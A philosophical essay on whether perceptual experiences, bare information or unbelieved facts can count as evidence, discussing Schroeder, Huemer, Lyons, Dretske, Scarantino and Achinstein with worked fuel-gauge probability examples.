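If a person can have evidence she neither knows nor believes, her experiences are the obvious candidates. On the quasi-justificatory account, the driver's experience of the low needle supports a belief about the fuel much as a premise would, even though an experience cannot itself be justified or unjustified.

The account assumes that experiences differ from beliefs, and the usual argument for this is that some illusions persist after you discover them. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines are the same length, but the one with fins splaying outwards at its ends looks longer than the one with arrowheads. If you measure them, you stop believing that they differ, but the line with the splayed fins still looks longer. If you then had to cut a piece of string to match each line, you would cut two equal pieces. So the appearance is distinct from the belief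 you had, and it doesn't guide what you do now.

One could reply that you now hold two conflicting beliefs. *Two dogmas of empirical justification* (Lyons 2020) mentions Jake Quilty-Dunn's proposal that part of seeing something as red is believing that it is red. But a person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines makes no mistake when they still look unequal to her. If she believed both that they were equal and that they were unequal, she would be making a mistake and ought to give up one of the beliefs.

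### The dilemma from Sellars and Davidson

Wilfrid Sellars and Donald Davidson both challenged the idea that experiences can be reasons, and their work suggests a dilemma. Suppose an experience has no propositional content, so that seeing a jar of mustard is just sensing a yellow patch. Then nothing in the experience can be true or false, and it is hard to see how it could be a reason to think that there is mustard in the fridge. If instead the experience presents mustard as being in the fridge, what it presents could be false, so it seems fair to ask what reason the subject has for accepting it, as we would ask about a belief. Either way, it doesn't seem that justification could start with experience.

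In *The Epistemology of Perception*, Siegel and Silins discuss Sellars, who considered whether knowledge could rest on acts of sensing that are neither correct nor incorrect. Davidson held that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, and he concluded that experiences merely cause beliefs.

Many philosophers now avoid the first half by holding that experiences have content about the external world, which the perceiver need not believe. Schroeder has a good reply to the second half. You can choose whether to look at a stick in water, but once you look, its appearing bent is not under your control and is not something you do for a reason. So it makes no sense to ask for your justification for its looking bent, and the experience isn't missing reasons it ought to have, as a belief can be.

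This reply shows only that experiences don't need justification. Headaches don't need it either, but a headache is no reason to believe that there is mustard in the fridge. Defenders of the account usually add that experiences have a distinctive feel. In *The Evidence in Perception*, Ali Hasan collects some descriptions of experiences as "forceful" or "assertive", or as feeling as if they reveal how things really are. Imagining a jar of mustard may have the same content as seeing one, but it lacks this feel.

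Siegel and Silins use pain as a model. Being in pain justifies you in believing that you are in pain, without separate grounds for trusting your beliefs about pain. They call this immediate justification, and it can still be defeated. If you seem to see a pool but know that water is unlikely in this part of the desert, you should suspect a mirage. Background beliefs can remove the support an experience gives, but that doesn't show that the experience depended on them to give it. Siegel and Silins also distinguish the claim that some experiences justify beliefs immediately from the much stronger claim that every experience with the content p immediately justifies believing p. Answering the dilemma requires only the weaker claim, which leaves room for further conditions, such as that the experience come from a reliable process.

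In *Do you see what I know?*, Littlejohn defends a version of Davidson's conclusion that doesn't depend on demanding reasons for experiences. If you believe that Agnes's eyes are blue and they aren't, you are mistaken. If they only look blue to you, you may still be agnostic about their colour, and then you aren't mistaken whatever colour they are. Littlejohn thinks you can't reason from the blueness of her eyes until you believe they are blue, just as an agnostic's reason for going to church can't be that it pleases God. A state that did commit you to their being blue would be a belief. The Müller-Lyer lines illustrate his point, since someone who has measured them can't conclude anything from one line's being longer. But her measurement is also a powerful defeater, so her case doesn't show whether an experience supplies a reason when there is no defeater. A person might also have a reason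 that she isn't yet using.

### Schroeder's scale

Schroeder arranges accounts of what it takes to have a proposition as evidence from liberal to restrictive. At the liberal end, a person needs only to be in a presentational state, one that presents the proposition as true. Beliefs and perceptual experiences, including hallucinations, are presentational, while wishes and suppositions are not.

| Account | What it takes to have p as evidence | Does a groundless belief that p suffice? | Does a hallucination that p suffice, if not believed? |
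|---|---|---|---|
| H=Pres | a presentational state with the content p | yes | yes |
| H=B | believing p | yes | no |
| H=JB | justifiably believing p | no | no |
| H=K | knowing p | no | no |

Only H=Pres does not require belief. It also seems to count far too much as evidence, such as Clarence's groundless belief that he will be president. The usual remedy is to require at least justified belief, based on the truism that you can't improve your evidential position by adopting an unjustified belief.

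Schroeder accepts the truism but explains it differently. He first clarifies which beliefs it covers. If Maria has excellent reason to believe something but believes it because of her horoscope, she still has good enough reason to believe what follows from it. The truism is about people like Clarence, who lack good enough reason in the first place. Applied to him, the argument runs as follows:

1. Clarence has no propositional justification for believing that he will be president, so he has insufficient reason to believe it.
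2. If he has insufficient reason to believe it, he has conclusive reason not to believe it.
3. If he has conclusive reason not to believe it, he has conclusive reason to leave it out of his reasoning about anything else, such as where he will be living in ten years.
4. If he has conclusive reason to leave it out, it is irrational for him to take it into account.
5. His belief adds to his propositional justification for some further conclusion only if it is rational for him to take it into account when reasoning about that conclusion.
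6. So his belief adds nothing to his justification for any further conclusion.

The argument is compatible with Clarence having the evidence, as H=Pres implies he can, but his evidence always comes with a defeater. This defeater undercuts his evidence for everything, whereas ordinary undercutting defeaters are more selective. For example, Tweety's being a bird is evidence both that she flies and that she has feathers, and learning that she nests in Antarctica undercuts it only as evidence that she flies.

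Schroeder thinks that intuitions that someone has no evidence at all, such as one might have about Clarence, are unreliable when evidence is weak. He argues for this with a well-known example in which you see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt, cackle and hurry away. Most epistemologists say that if you know Tom has an identical twin, you no longer have any evidence that Tom stole a book. But if there were a third identical brother, you would need more additional evidence to show that Tom did it than you would with two, so what you saw must have been some evidence when there were only two. If the brothers are equally likely to have been there, the probability that you saw Tom falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which is still much higher than if you had seen nothing. Schroeder thinks we slip into saying that weak reasons don't exist because there is usually no point in mentioning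 reasons that obviously won't settle the matter.

The Grabit cases show that people mistake weak evidence for none. But Clarence's evidence is supposed to have no weight at all, so adding brothers to the case can't reveal any. Schroeder says he is more interested in explaining why such a belief gives no support than in whether it is more natural to call it defeated evidence or no evidence.

### Does lack of justification guarantee defeat?

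Schroeder says that step 2 follows from the definitions of "sufficient" and "conclusive". Littlejohn gives grounds for doubting this in his reply to a similar argument by Errol Lord. If the beer is free, Agnes has sufficient money for beer even if she is broke. Likewise, if there is no reason against doing something, she may have all the reason she needs to do it without having any reason in favour. Littlejohn agrees that we need evidence for most beliefs, but he thinks this is because we would lack knowledge without it, not because of what "sufficient" means. Step 2 is still plausible for Clarence, but it relies on a substantial claim about belief.

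It is also unclear what Clarence's conclusive reason is. Schroeder says that such a reason usually consists largely of evidence against the belief, and Clarence has plenty of that, since hardly anyone becomes president. But suppose I believe, on no grounds, that the number of ducks in the world is even. I have no evidence that it is odd, so my reason for suspending judgement must be something like the fact that my evidence is balanced. The argument concerns reasons that a person *has*, and according to H=Pres, having a reason requires a belief or an experience that presents it as true. I may never have thought about my evidence, and if no belief or experience of mine presents it as balanced, I don't seem to have the defeater. Schroeder allows that some reasons to suspend judgement are not evidence against the belief, so he might exempt them from the requirement, but then H=Pres would no longer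 cover all the reasons that matter to rational belief.

A more serious problem is that Schroeder assumes Clarence's belief is unjustified. On H=Pres, Clarence's belief that he will be president gives him the proposition that he will be president as evidence, and that proposition entails itself. If nothing defeats this evidence, the belief is justified. If the belief is unjustified, it follows by Schroeder's argument that something defeats the evidence. Both descriptions are consistent. To rule out the first, we need to say that a belief can't help justify itself. That is surely true, but Schroeder says that when it perceptually seems to you that p, you have p as a reason to believe p, and that no other evidence for p could be better. So a defender of H=Pres needs to explain why an experience can help justify believing p when a belief in p cannot, even though both present p as true.

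Schroeder defends step 3 by saying that we shouldn't rely in our reasoning on things we don't believe. This is awkward for anyone who counts the driver's experience as evidence, since she doesn't believe that the needle is low. Schroeder could reply that the rule only forbids relying on something without believing it. The driver can obey the rule by forming the belief, but Clarence can't reasonably do the same.

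Known illusions fit the argument much better. After measuring the Müller-Lyer lines, you have conclusive reason not to believe that one is longer, and so conclusive reason not to use that proposition in your reasoning. H=Pres implies that you still have the proposition as evidence, but that it is worthless. This seems a reasonable description of looking at the figure.

If the argument fails for beliefs, one could accept H=Pres for experiences and require that beliefs be justified. Schroeder calls such combinations mixed views and thinks they leave "based on evidence" with two different meanings. He says philosophers end up with them because, if all evidence must be justifiably believed, perceptual beliefs that we don't infer from anything rest on no evidence. Requiring experiences to be justified wouldn't help, because no experiences are justified. Requiring knowledge would again treat people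 differently even though their experiences are exactly alike.

I don't see why a mixed view has to be arbitrary. Schroeder himself says that we hold beliefs for reasons and don't have experiences for reasons. If so, it is natural for beliefs to have to meet a standard that doesn't apply to experiences. He claims only that H=Pres deserves to be taken seriously, and admits that he hasn't shown that belief and perceptual experience form a single kind.

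### Appearances as justifiers

In *Evidence Is Seemings*, Michael Huemer treats appearances as the source of all justification. His principle, phenomenal conservatism, is that it is rational to presume that things are the way they seem until you have reason for doubt, and that reason must also come from appearances. The principle covers memories and intuitions as well as sensory experiences. It seems obvious, when you think about it, that if a=b and b=c then a=c, and Huemer holds that this seeming justifies the belief. A detective may infer a suspect's guilt from DNA, and that reasoning traces back to someone who had a visual appearance of a hair.

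Huemer's test case is a perfectly realistic hallucination of a porcupine. The person isn't aware of a porcupine, because there isn't one, but she still seems justified in believing that there is. So justification depends on appearance rather than awareness. A defender of E=K will disagree about the case, and someone who thinks reliability matters may too. Huemer also gives a more general argument against them. If some factor unconnected to appearances made belief in P justified and belief in Q unjustified, the subject would have to say that P and Q seem equally good to her in every respect but that she believes only P, for no apparent reason, which no rational person would say.

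The argument shows that the subject couldn't rationally explain treating the two beliefs differently. An opponent can accept this and still say that only one of them is justified, just as one of two equally convincing witnesses may be lying. Huemer also argues that denying his principle is self-defeating, because the denial would rest on appearances. But a critic can agree that she believes what seems right to her and hold that her own belief is justified for some other reason, such as the reliability of the process that produced it.

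Maria Lasonen-Aarnio objects that, under probability theory, an appearance sometimes can't give any support. In a continuous space, the prior probability that two lines have exactly the same length is 0. By Bayes' theorem, P(h|e) = P(h) × P(e|h)/P(e), so if P(h) is 0 and P(e) is not, P(h|e) is also 0. The lines' looking equal therefore can't raise the probability that they are. Huemer replies that human vision isn't precise enough for lines to look *exactly* equal. They look equal to within some margin, and the prior probability that they are equal to within that margin is above 0.

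She also objects that beliefs can affect how things seem. An irrational belief might cause an appearance long after the person has forgotten the belief. Huemer compares this to writing a false diary entry about petting a black cat and reading it ten years later, when you have every reason to trust it. The comparison works for forgotten causes but is less convincing for Peter Markie's prospector, whose current desire for gold makes a yellow nugget look like gold to him. If his experience gives him less justification than an expert's would, then the cause of an experience affects what it can justify, even though nobody is justified or unjustified in having the experience.

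Lasonen-Aarnio objects that people can be justified in believing things they learned long ago, even when no present appearance supports them. Huemer accepts this and replies that we need evidence only to acquire a belief, and that to keep one we need only a working memory and no defeaters. On his view, then, some justified beliefs have no present evidence, whether from appearances or anything else.

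### The state and its content

When the driver experiences the needle as low, her evidence might be the experience itself or what it presents, that the needle is low. These can support different conclusions. Piazza's *Weak Non-Evidentialism* describes Agatha, who is being treated for amnesia and now seems to remember eating cereal for breakfast. The fact that she seems to remember this is evidence that the treatment is working, but the proposition that she ate cereal is not. After you measure the Müller-Lyer lines and find them equal, you can't use the proposition that one is longer as evidence, but the fact that it still looks longer is good evidence that you are looking at a Müller-Lyer figure.

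Hasan considers three candidates for the evidence that perception gives us, and finds a difficulty with each. Suppose you see a tomato. Your evidence might be the external fact that there is a tomato in front of you. But then someone with a perfect hallucination of a tomato lacks your evidence, and it is odd to say that she is less justified than you are.

Your evidence might instead be an internal fact, that you are having an experience as of a tomato. You share this evidence with the person hallucinating, but it is about your mind, and it is unclear why it would make it probable that there is a tomato. The fact that you *believe* there is a tomato wouldn't make this probable, and Hasan asks why an appearance would be better evidence than a belief. One answer is that past appearances have fitted together in ways that real objects would explain. But a newly created duplicate of you would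 have no past appearances, and you can't survey all your memories at once.

The remaining candidate, which H=Pres implies, is the proposition that there is a tomato, whether or not it is true. This proposition is about the world, and both people can have it. But we still need to know why an appearance supplies the proposition when a belief doesn't. If the answer is the special feel of appearances, then the evidence seems to include the fact that you have a state with that feel, which is again an internal fact. Hasan adds that if p itself is your evidence for p, it is hard to see how your justification could be less than conclusive.

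Hasan tentatively suggests that the evidence is a richer internal fact. When you look at a tree, you are aware of many sensory details arranged as a tree's would be. The lines of a drawn cube can appear as a cube seen from above, as a cube seen from below or, with some effort, as a flat pattern, so the arrangement is something more than the lines. A real arrangement of objects explains better than accident why so many details fit together and fit with what you feel as you move and touch things. This is a better reason to count appearances as evidence than how they feel. It may not help the driver, because Hasan says that a person can be aware of details without being aware of how they are arranged.

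Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that a person's evidence consists of her mental states. On Kevin McCain's version of their account, a state is evidence for P if P is part of the best explanation available to her of why she is in that state, or if P is available to her as a consequence of that explanation. Suppose Laura looks out of the window and it seems to her that the wind is moving the trees. The best explanation available to her of why she has this experience is that the wind is moving the trees, so the experience is evidence that it is, even though she has no belief about the experience.

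Piazza argues that this account fails for inference. Rebecca believes her window is broken and valuables are missing from her safe, and she infers there has been a burglary. A burglary explains why the window is broken, but her seeing it explains why she *believes* it is broken. So if evidence consists of states, her beliefs are not evidence of a burglary, and if evidence consists of propositions, Laura has no evidence about the trees unless she forms a belief about her experience.

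Both halves of this are open to question. The burglary explains the broken window, which explains what Rebecca saw, which explains her belief, so the burglary does seem to be part of a full explanation of her belief. And Piazza assumes that Laura can have a proposition about her own experience as evidence only by believing it, which is the belief requirement restricted to facts about one's own mind. A philosopher who rejects that requirement can say that Laura has the proposition as evidence just by undergoing the experience.

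Conee and Feldman also dispute Williamson's argument that evidence must consist of propositions because hypotheses explain propositions. They say that an explanation of World War I may end with the proposition that the war occurred, but it explains the war itself. Piazza replies with the story of a soldier who meets Death in a market and flees to Samarkand, where, unknown to him, Death has an appointment with him. His fear and his belief that the appointment is elsewhere explain why he went to Samarkand, but not why he went to the place of his appointment. If these are the same event, the event itself can't be what his fear and belief explain. The story shows that explanations depend on how we describe what happened. It gives a reason to think that we explain the proposition "Laura has this experience", but it doesn't show that she must believe that proposition.

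### Is perception like inference?

Lyons rejects the comparison between experiences and premises altogether. He argues against both the claim that experiences give us propositional justification for perceptual beliefs and the claim that we base those beliefs on experiences as we base conclusions on premises.

Lyons argues against the first claim using Frank Jackson's example of Mary, who sees red for the first time. Without clues from the context, she has no idea that the colour is red, so her experience doesn't justify her in believing that it is. She lacks the sense of the colour *as red* that the rest of us have. Lyons argues that this sense couldn't justify the belief alone, since someone might have it with no visual experience at all, as in some descriptions of blindsight. He thinks that combining the sense with the experience doesn't help either. If Mary's new experience came with a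 sense of redness by pure coincidence, she would be no more justified than if it had come with a sense of blueness.

Perhaps not, but for people who have learned their colours, it is no coincidence that the two go together. Lyons also leaves open Matthew McGrath's view that Mary's experience justifies a belief that the thing has *this* look, a look she could later learn to connect with the word "red".

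Lyons suggests that when people fail to notice a large change in a scene, their experience may change in the way Mary's does without any change in what they take themselves to see. Moe's bare lip and the driver's needle could be such cases. If the driver experiences the look of the dashboard without any sense of the needle as low, then by Lyons's reasoning her experience gives her no justification for believing that it is low. But she can recognise a low needle when she attends to one, whereas Mary can't yet recognise red. The view that the driver has evidence depends on this difference mattering.

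Lyons uses timing to argue against the second claim. In experiments by Simon Thorpe and colleagues, brain responses distinguished photographs with animals from those without within about 150 milliseconds, and people could move their eyes to the picture with the animal in as little as 120 milliseconds. Proposed markers of conscious experience come later, at 180 to 240 milliseconds on some accounts and 300 to 500 on another, and a belief can't rest on an experience that hasn't happened yet. People also tend to detect that a picture contains an animal before they can say whether it is a bird or a monkey, and medical experts can often tell that a slide is abnormal before they can say where the abnormality is. It is hard to say what visual experience these judgements could rest on.

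Lyons takes the fast eye movements to show belief because people make them deliberately, following an instruction. This is debatable, because if a belief must guide reasoning as well as action, an eye movement at 120 milliseconds may show only that the visual system has sorted the pictures. Experiences might also sustain beliefs that have already formed. Lyons replies that usually what matters in such cases is that we would notice if the experience were missing. You would stop believing that it was raining if I told you it had stopped, but you don't base your belief on my silence. He therefore allows experience a role in defeat. The timing results also concern how beliefs arise, and so doxastic justification. They don't show that the driver lacks good enough reason to believe something about the needle, unless having a reason requires being able to base a belief on it.

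Wright, in *Perceptual Justification*, compares the quasi-inferential model, on which looks justify beliefs, with an alternative that doesn't start from private experiences. He thinks the quasi-inferential model works best for a narrow range of judgements, such as that something is red, where knowing how red things look is both necessary and sufficient for understanding what red is. Tyre pumps can look like almost anything, so seeing that something is a tyre pump also takes background knowledge.

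Even for colours, the model depends on many conditions, including decent light and working eyes. Wright observes that we can't check every such condition, because each check would have conditions of its own. In practice we let people, including small children, take most of them for granted. But if someone claims to be justified and we ask whether she is assuming that her eyes work, it would be absurd for her to answer that she needs no view on the matter. So an experience may justify a belief without giving a reflective person enough to defend it.

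Wright's alternative begins with Fred, who sorts day-old chicks by sex very accurately. He has to look at them, but the verdict pops into his head. His track record may justify his beliefs, but Wright denies that perception does, because nothing shows that the chicks look male or female to him. Wright introduces registration states to distinguish Fred from an ordinary perceiver. A registration state carries the content of an appearance before the subject forms any belief. It is a real relation between the subject and her surroundings, so the victim of a deceiving demon has none. Whether that makes the victim's beliefs unjustified depends, Wright thinks, on whether we care more about truth or coherence, and the victim can't pursue one without sacrificing the other.

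The two models therefore disagree about hallucination but agree that a state with content comes before belief and can justify it. Someone who doesn't want to count private experiences as evidence doesn't have to accept the belief requirement. If the driver's eyes have registered, in Wright's sense, the needle's position, she could be justified in believing that the needle is low without yet believing it.

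### Justification without evidence

Another view is that perception justifies beliefs, but not by supplying evidence. Piazza finds this view in James Pryor's dogmatism. Pryor says that having an experience as of p is enough to give you justification for believing p, but that calling the experience your evidence would be misleading, because it suggests that you are reasoning from a premise about your own mind. If you notice that you are having the experience, you may get some additional justification by inference.

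Piazza reserves the word "evidence" for propositions from which one can infer what they are evidence for, so Pryor's experiences do not qualify. They would qualify if evidence were whatever supports a proposition, and nothing Piazza says implies that they cannot justify beliefs. His disagreement with the quasi-justificatory account is therefore mostly about whether to use the word for something that works so differently from a premise. He admits that he still has to explain how experiences justify beliefs. The usual explanation appeals to how experiences feel, and the prospector case is a problem for it.

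Littlejohn disagrees more substantially. He argues that if we come to know something by believing it, we have broken no rule about what to believe, so our belief is justified. He thinks we can know some things "straight off", such as whether our legs are crossed, without prior evidence. We can't know straight off whether infection rates fell last month, and without evidence we could only be right by luck. Conee and Feldman might answer that the feeling in our legs is evidence. Littlejohn needs to say that such feelings only help to produce the belief and aren't evidence for it.

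Schroeder has argued in later work that we need perceptual evidence to explain defeat. If a tile looks red and you learn that you are wearing rose-coloured glasses, you should stop believing that it is red, and the natural explanation is that what you saw no longer supports the belief. Littlejohn proposes instead that a defeater is a sign that you are not in a position to know. Learning about the glasses makes it less likely that, if you believed the tile was red, you would know it, and once that probability falls below some threshold, you shouldn't believe it. This explains the case without treating the experience as evidence, although what you learned about the glasses is still evidence.

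Littlejohn also holds that we should believe what we are in a position to know. The driver needs only to glance down to know that the needle is low. If that puts her in a position to know it, she should believe it, even though she has no evidence for it. But she can't tell directly how much petrol is in the tank, so for that she needs evidence. Her evidence would be the needle's position, which on Littlejohn's view she doesn't have as evidence until she knows it. On H=Pres, she already has evidence that the tank is nearly empty if her experience presents the needle as low.

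## Evidence as information

On H=Pres, the driver has evidence because her experience presents the needle as low. On the bare-information account, the needle's position is evidence that the tank is nearly empty because it depends on how much fuel is left, and it would still be evidence if the car were in a locked garage. For the same reason, a tree's 52 rings are evidence of its age, and a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature in the room. These facts are evidence even if nobody believes them, notices them or is able to use them.

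The account treats brain states in the same way. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske 1983) describes someone who glances around a well-lit room with 28 people in plain view. She doesn't count them and could only guess how many there were. Dretske holds that her visual experience still contained the information that there were 28, much as a photograph would. So on the bare-information account, her experience is evidence that there were 28. The case resembles Neta's speckled hen, but unlike Neta's view, the account doesn't imply that she ought to be confident of the number.

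Dretske wanted to explain belief and knowledge in terms of information, so he needed a kind of information that could exist before anyone believed anything. He was not offering a theory of evidence. He even thought that you need no evidence to know that there is wine in a bottle standing in good light in front of you. On his view, you know it if the information that there is wine causes your belief. The bare-information account borrows his notion of information to explain evidence.

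### Dretske's definition

According to Dretske, a signal r carries the information that s is F exactly when

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Suppose you learn that your opponent's knight has not moved to a certain square. If you already know that it moved either there or to one other square, what you learn carries the information that it is on the other square. Otherwise, it carries only the information that the knight is not on the first square.

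The probabilities must reflect a lawful dependence rather than a coincidence. Suppose your room and your neighbour's are both at 72°F. Your thermometer carries information about your room but not your neighbour's, because it wouldn't read 72 unless your room were at that temperature, but it would still read 72 if your neighbour's room were colder.

Dretske has several reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. Suppose 0.9 were enough. A signal might make it 0.91 probable that a bird is male and 0.91 probable that it is young, and so carry both pieces of information. But if the two are independent, the probability that it is a young male is only about 0.83, so the signal would not carry that information. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A less than 0.9 probable, even though each link meets the threshold.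 Dretske thinks a copy of a copy should carry whatever information the original carried, which he calls the xerox principle. He also thinks any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that you have the information that it is.

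One objection is that hardly any signal meets this standard. Dretske replies that we always work out probabilities while holding some conditions fixed, which he calls channel conditions. The spring in a voltmeter could in principle behave like putty, but we set the probability of that at 0 when we ask what the pointer indicates. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, still thinks it is a mistake to require a probability of 1, and Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, argues that many sources of error, such as children who ring doorbells and run away, are too common to set aside. Similarly, if a fuel gauge reads low one time in twenty when the tank isn't nearly empty, a low reading doesn't carry the information that the tank is nearly empty by Dretske's standard.

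### Raising the probability

Scarantino proposes a weaker definition, on which a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state of affairs relative to some background d. For e to be evidence for p, the change must be upwards:

P(p | e and d) > P(p | d).

Raising the probability of something is different from often occurring together with it. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* illustrates this with Robert Rescorla's experiments on rats. When the probability of a shock was 0.4 with a tone and 0 without it, the rats associated the two as strongly as they could. They learned nearly as well when the probabilities were 0.2 and 0. When the probability was 0.2 with or without the tone, they learned hardly anything, although the tone still came with a shock one time in five.

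A common measure of how strongly e supports p is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of e if p is true divided by the probability of e if p is false:

P(e | p) / P(e | not-p).

If the ratio is above 1, e raises the probability of p. If it is below 1, e lowers it, and if it is exactly 1, e makes no difference.

Suppose the tank is nearly empty on one drive in ten, so the prior probability of p is 0.1. The gauge reads low with probability 0.95 if the tank is nearly empty and 0.05 if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19. In 1,000 drives, the tank is nearly empty on 100, and the gauge reads low on 95 of those. On the other 900 drives, it reads low 45 times. That makes 140 low readings, of which 95 are correct, so the probability that the tank is nearly empty given a low reading is 95/140, or about 0.68. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 19 gives the same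 answer, as odds of 19 to 9.

So even though the gauge is right 95% of the time, nearly a third of its low readings are wrong. Scarantino, following Rudolf Carnap, distinguishes how much a signal raises a probability from how high the probability ends up. He measures the change by dividing the new probability by the old one and taking the base-2 logarithm. For the low reading, this is about 2.8 bits.

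This definition doesn't satisfy Dretske's form of the xerox principle, since support can weaken along a chain. Suppose a passenger reads the gauge aloud and gets it wrong one time in ten. When she says "low", the likelihood ratio is only about 6, and the probability that the tank is nearly empty is about 0.41. This weakening seems right for evidence, because we trust second-hand reports less than the readings they describe.

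### The same reading against different backgrounds

How much a low reading supports the claim that the tank is nearly empty depends on what else we take as given.

| Background | Prior probability | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a low reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary drive | 0.1 | 19 | 0.68 |
| She filled the tank twenty minutes ago | 0.001 | 19 | 0.02 |
| She has driven 300 miles since filling it | 0.5 | 19 | 0.95 |
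| The gauge reads low 95% of the time, whatever is in the tank | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A mechanic has wired the gauge backwards | 0.1 | 1/19 | 0.006 |

If she has just filled the tank, the reading makes it almost 19 times more probable that the tank is nearly empty, but that is still very improbable. If the gauge sticks, the reading carries no information about the fuel, and if the wires are crossed, the reading is evidence that the tank is *not* nearly empty.

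Scarantino cites a similar reversal devised by I. J. Good. Suppose you know you live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. You pick a bird at random and it is a black crow. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, where not all crows are black. So, given what you know, seeing a black crow is evidence against the claim that all crows are black.

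If the background k is what the receiver knows, as Dretske says, and knowledge requires belief, then the information a signal carries for her depends partly on her beliefs. Dretske claims that we can eliminate k by applying the definition repeatedly until we reach information that depends on no prior knowledge, but Scarantino knows of no detailed account of how to do this. In Scarantino's own account, the background can include propositions that nobody knows. Once we fix the background, what a signal supports is objective, but he still calls information mind-dependent because the background is one that some possible recipient might have.

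A defender of the bare-information account should follow Scarantino, but she then has to say which propositions go into the background. She can't include every truth, because the background would then already settle whether the tank is nearly empty, and the needle would add nothing. If she includes only what a particular person knows, evidence again depends on someone's beliefs. The best answer is probably that the claim "the needle's position is evidence that the tank is nearly empty" is incomplete until we specify a background, and that people who make such claims usually have ordinary cars and gauges in mind.

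### Achinstein's kinds of evidence

The philosopher of science Peter Achinstein also thinks that something can be evidence regardless of what anyone believes, but he requires more of it than a change in probability. In *Why Philosophical Theories of Evidence Are (and Ought To Be) Ignored by Scientists*, Achinstein (2022) objects that scientists want a good reason to believe a hypothesis, and that standard theories of objective evidence are too weak to give them one.

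*A Tool-Based View of Theories of Evidence* (Huang 2019) explains Achinstein's four concepts of evidence. Potential evidence is a truth that provides a good reason to believe a hypothesis, whatever anyone thinks about it, though the hypothesis may be false. It must make the hypothesis more than 1/2 probable and have a suitable explanatory connection with it. Veridical evidence also requires the hypothesis to be true. Evidence relative to an epistemic situation is whatever would justify anyone in that situation, with its techniques and background knowledge, in believing the hypothesis. Subjective evidence is whatever a person or community takes to be evidence, as when spectators at a trial think the defendant must be guilty because he has a previous conviction.

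Suppose the police in the 1970s find a bloodstain containing a murderer's DNA. Nobody can yet read DNA profiles, so the stain doesn't justify anyone in believing that he did it. On Achinstein's view, the stain is still a good reason to believe that he did. The bare-information account also counts the stain as evidence, because the DNA in it depends on who bled there.

The two views differ on another of Huang's examples. Investigators find K's DNA on a piece of duct tape at a crime scene, and any experienced investigator would conclude that K is the killer. In fact the DNA got there by accident. The tape is evidence relative to the investigators' situation, but on Achinstein's view it isn't a good reason to believe that K is the killer. On the bare-information account, whether the DNA is evidence depends on the background information. The DNA makes K's guilt more probable if we leave out the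 accident, but may not if we include it.

In *Philosophy of Science Matters*, Leplin reports that several of Achinstein's critics, including Helen Longino and Philip Kitcher, think science needs only truth and evidence relative to a situation. Achinstein replies that our *judgements* about evidence depend on context, but that what we are judging does not.

### Is there too much of it?

Light from a distant star carries information about what the star is made of, and tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed. If anything that raises the probability of a proposition is evidence for it, almost everything is evidence for a huge number of propositions. This can sound odd. In Achinstein's example, the Olympic swimmer Mark Spitz goes swimming, which makes it slightly more probable that he has just drowned but is hardly evidence that he has.

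One can reply that it is evidence, but very weak evidence. As with Schroeder's Tom Grabit, people tend to say that there is no evidence when there is too little to be worth mentioning. If the coastguard found a drowned man who had to be either Spitz or his neighbour, it would be quite natural to cite the fact that only Spitz went swimming. The standard in American law is also low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence* quotes Federal Rule of Evidence 401, under which evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Kenna, defending the probabilistic view against Achinstein, says that a newspaper report that makes a claim more probable gives us more reason to believe it than we had before. *Belief, Evidence, and Uncertainty* likewise rejects any conceptual connection between evidence for a hypothesis and good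 reason to believe it.

Achinstein's higher standard has an awkward consequence for the fuel gauge. If the prior probability that the tank is nearly empty is 0.1, a low reading raises it to 0.68, which passes his test of being above 1/2. If the prior is 0.05, the same reading raises it to exactly 0.5, so by that test the reading is not evidence. Yet the gauge works equally well in both cases. It is more natural to say that the reading is equally strong evidence in both, but that a nearly empty tank was less probable to begin with in the second.

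Nelson Goodman had a different worry about evidence that is too easy to get, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the coins in someone's pocket. Finding that one coin is a nickel makes it more probable that they all are, but only because one fewer coin could turn out not to be. It needn't make you any more confident about the next coin. If there are three coins, each with an independent probability of 1/2 of being a nickel, finding that the first is a nickel raises the probability that all three are from 1/8 to 1/4, while the probability that the next one is stays at 1/2. The probabilistic view can accept this, as long as we specify which proposition the first coin is evidence for.

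None of these replies explains how all this evidence relates to any particular person. The historian R. G. Collingwood thought that the whole perceptible world is potentially evidence for a historian, but becomes actual evidence only to the extent that he can use it. On the bare-information account, it is already actual evidence, and we need a separate account of what it takes for someone to *have* it.

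### Evidence that misleads

Dretske says that a signal can carry the information that s is F only if s is F, and that false information is not a kind of information. But the *Notes to Evidence* describe misleading evidence as genuine evidence for something false, unlike fake evidence, which only seems to meet the conditions for being evidence. Because misleading evidence is genuine, it can be reasonable to believe what it supports. If evidence for p had to carry the information that p in Dretske's sense, the fingerprints in Williamson's case of the framed woman would not be evidence of her guilt.

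This is a strong reason to prefer the weaker definition. On that definition, 45 of the 140 low readings are misleading, but all 140 are evidence that the tank is nearly empty. It is less clear what information the 45 carry. Stegmann compares several answers to the same question about a doorbell that rings when there is no visitor. Nicholas Shea's theory seems to imply that the ring carries the false information that there is a visitor. Ruth Millikan holds that it carries no information about a visitor because it lacks the usual cause, but this means that carrying information takes more than correlation. Stegmann finds a better answer in work by Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini, on which the ring carries the information that there is a visitor *with some increased probability*. That information is true even if nobody is at the door.

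False testimony can be handled similarly. Williamson (2025), in *The Content of Legal Evidence*, imagines a witness who falsely testifies that Mr Brown spent the night with her. Her testimony gives the court the true proposition that she said this, rather than the false proposition that he was with her. The true proposition makes his alibi more probable. The case can be treated the same way on the bare-information account, but without Williamson's requirement of knowledge.

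### One reading, many hypotheses

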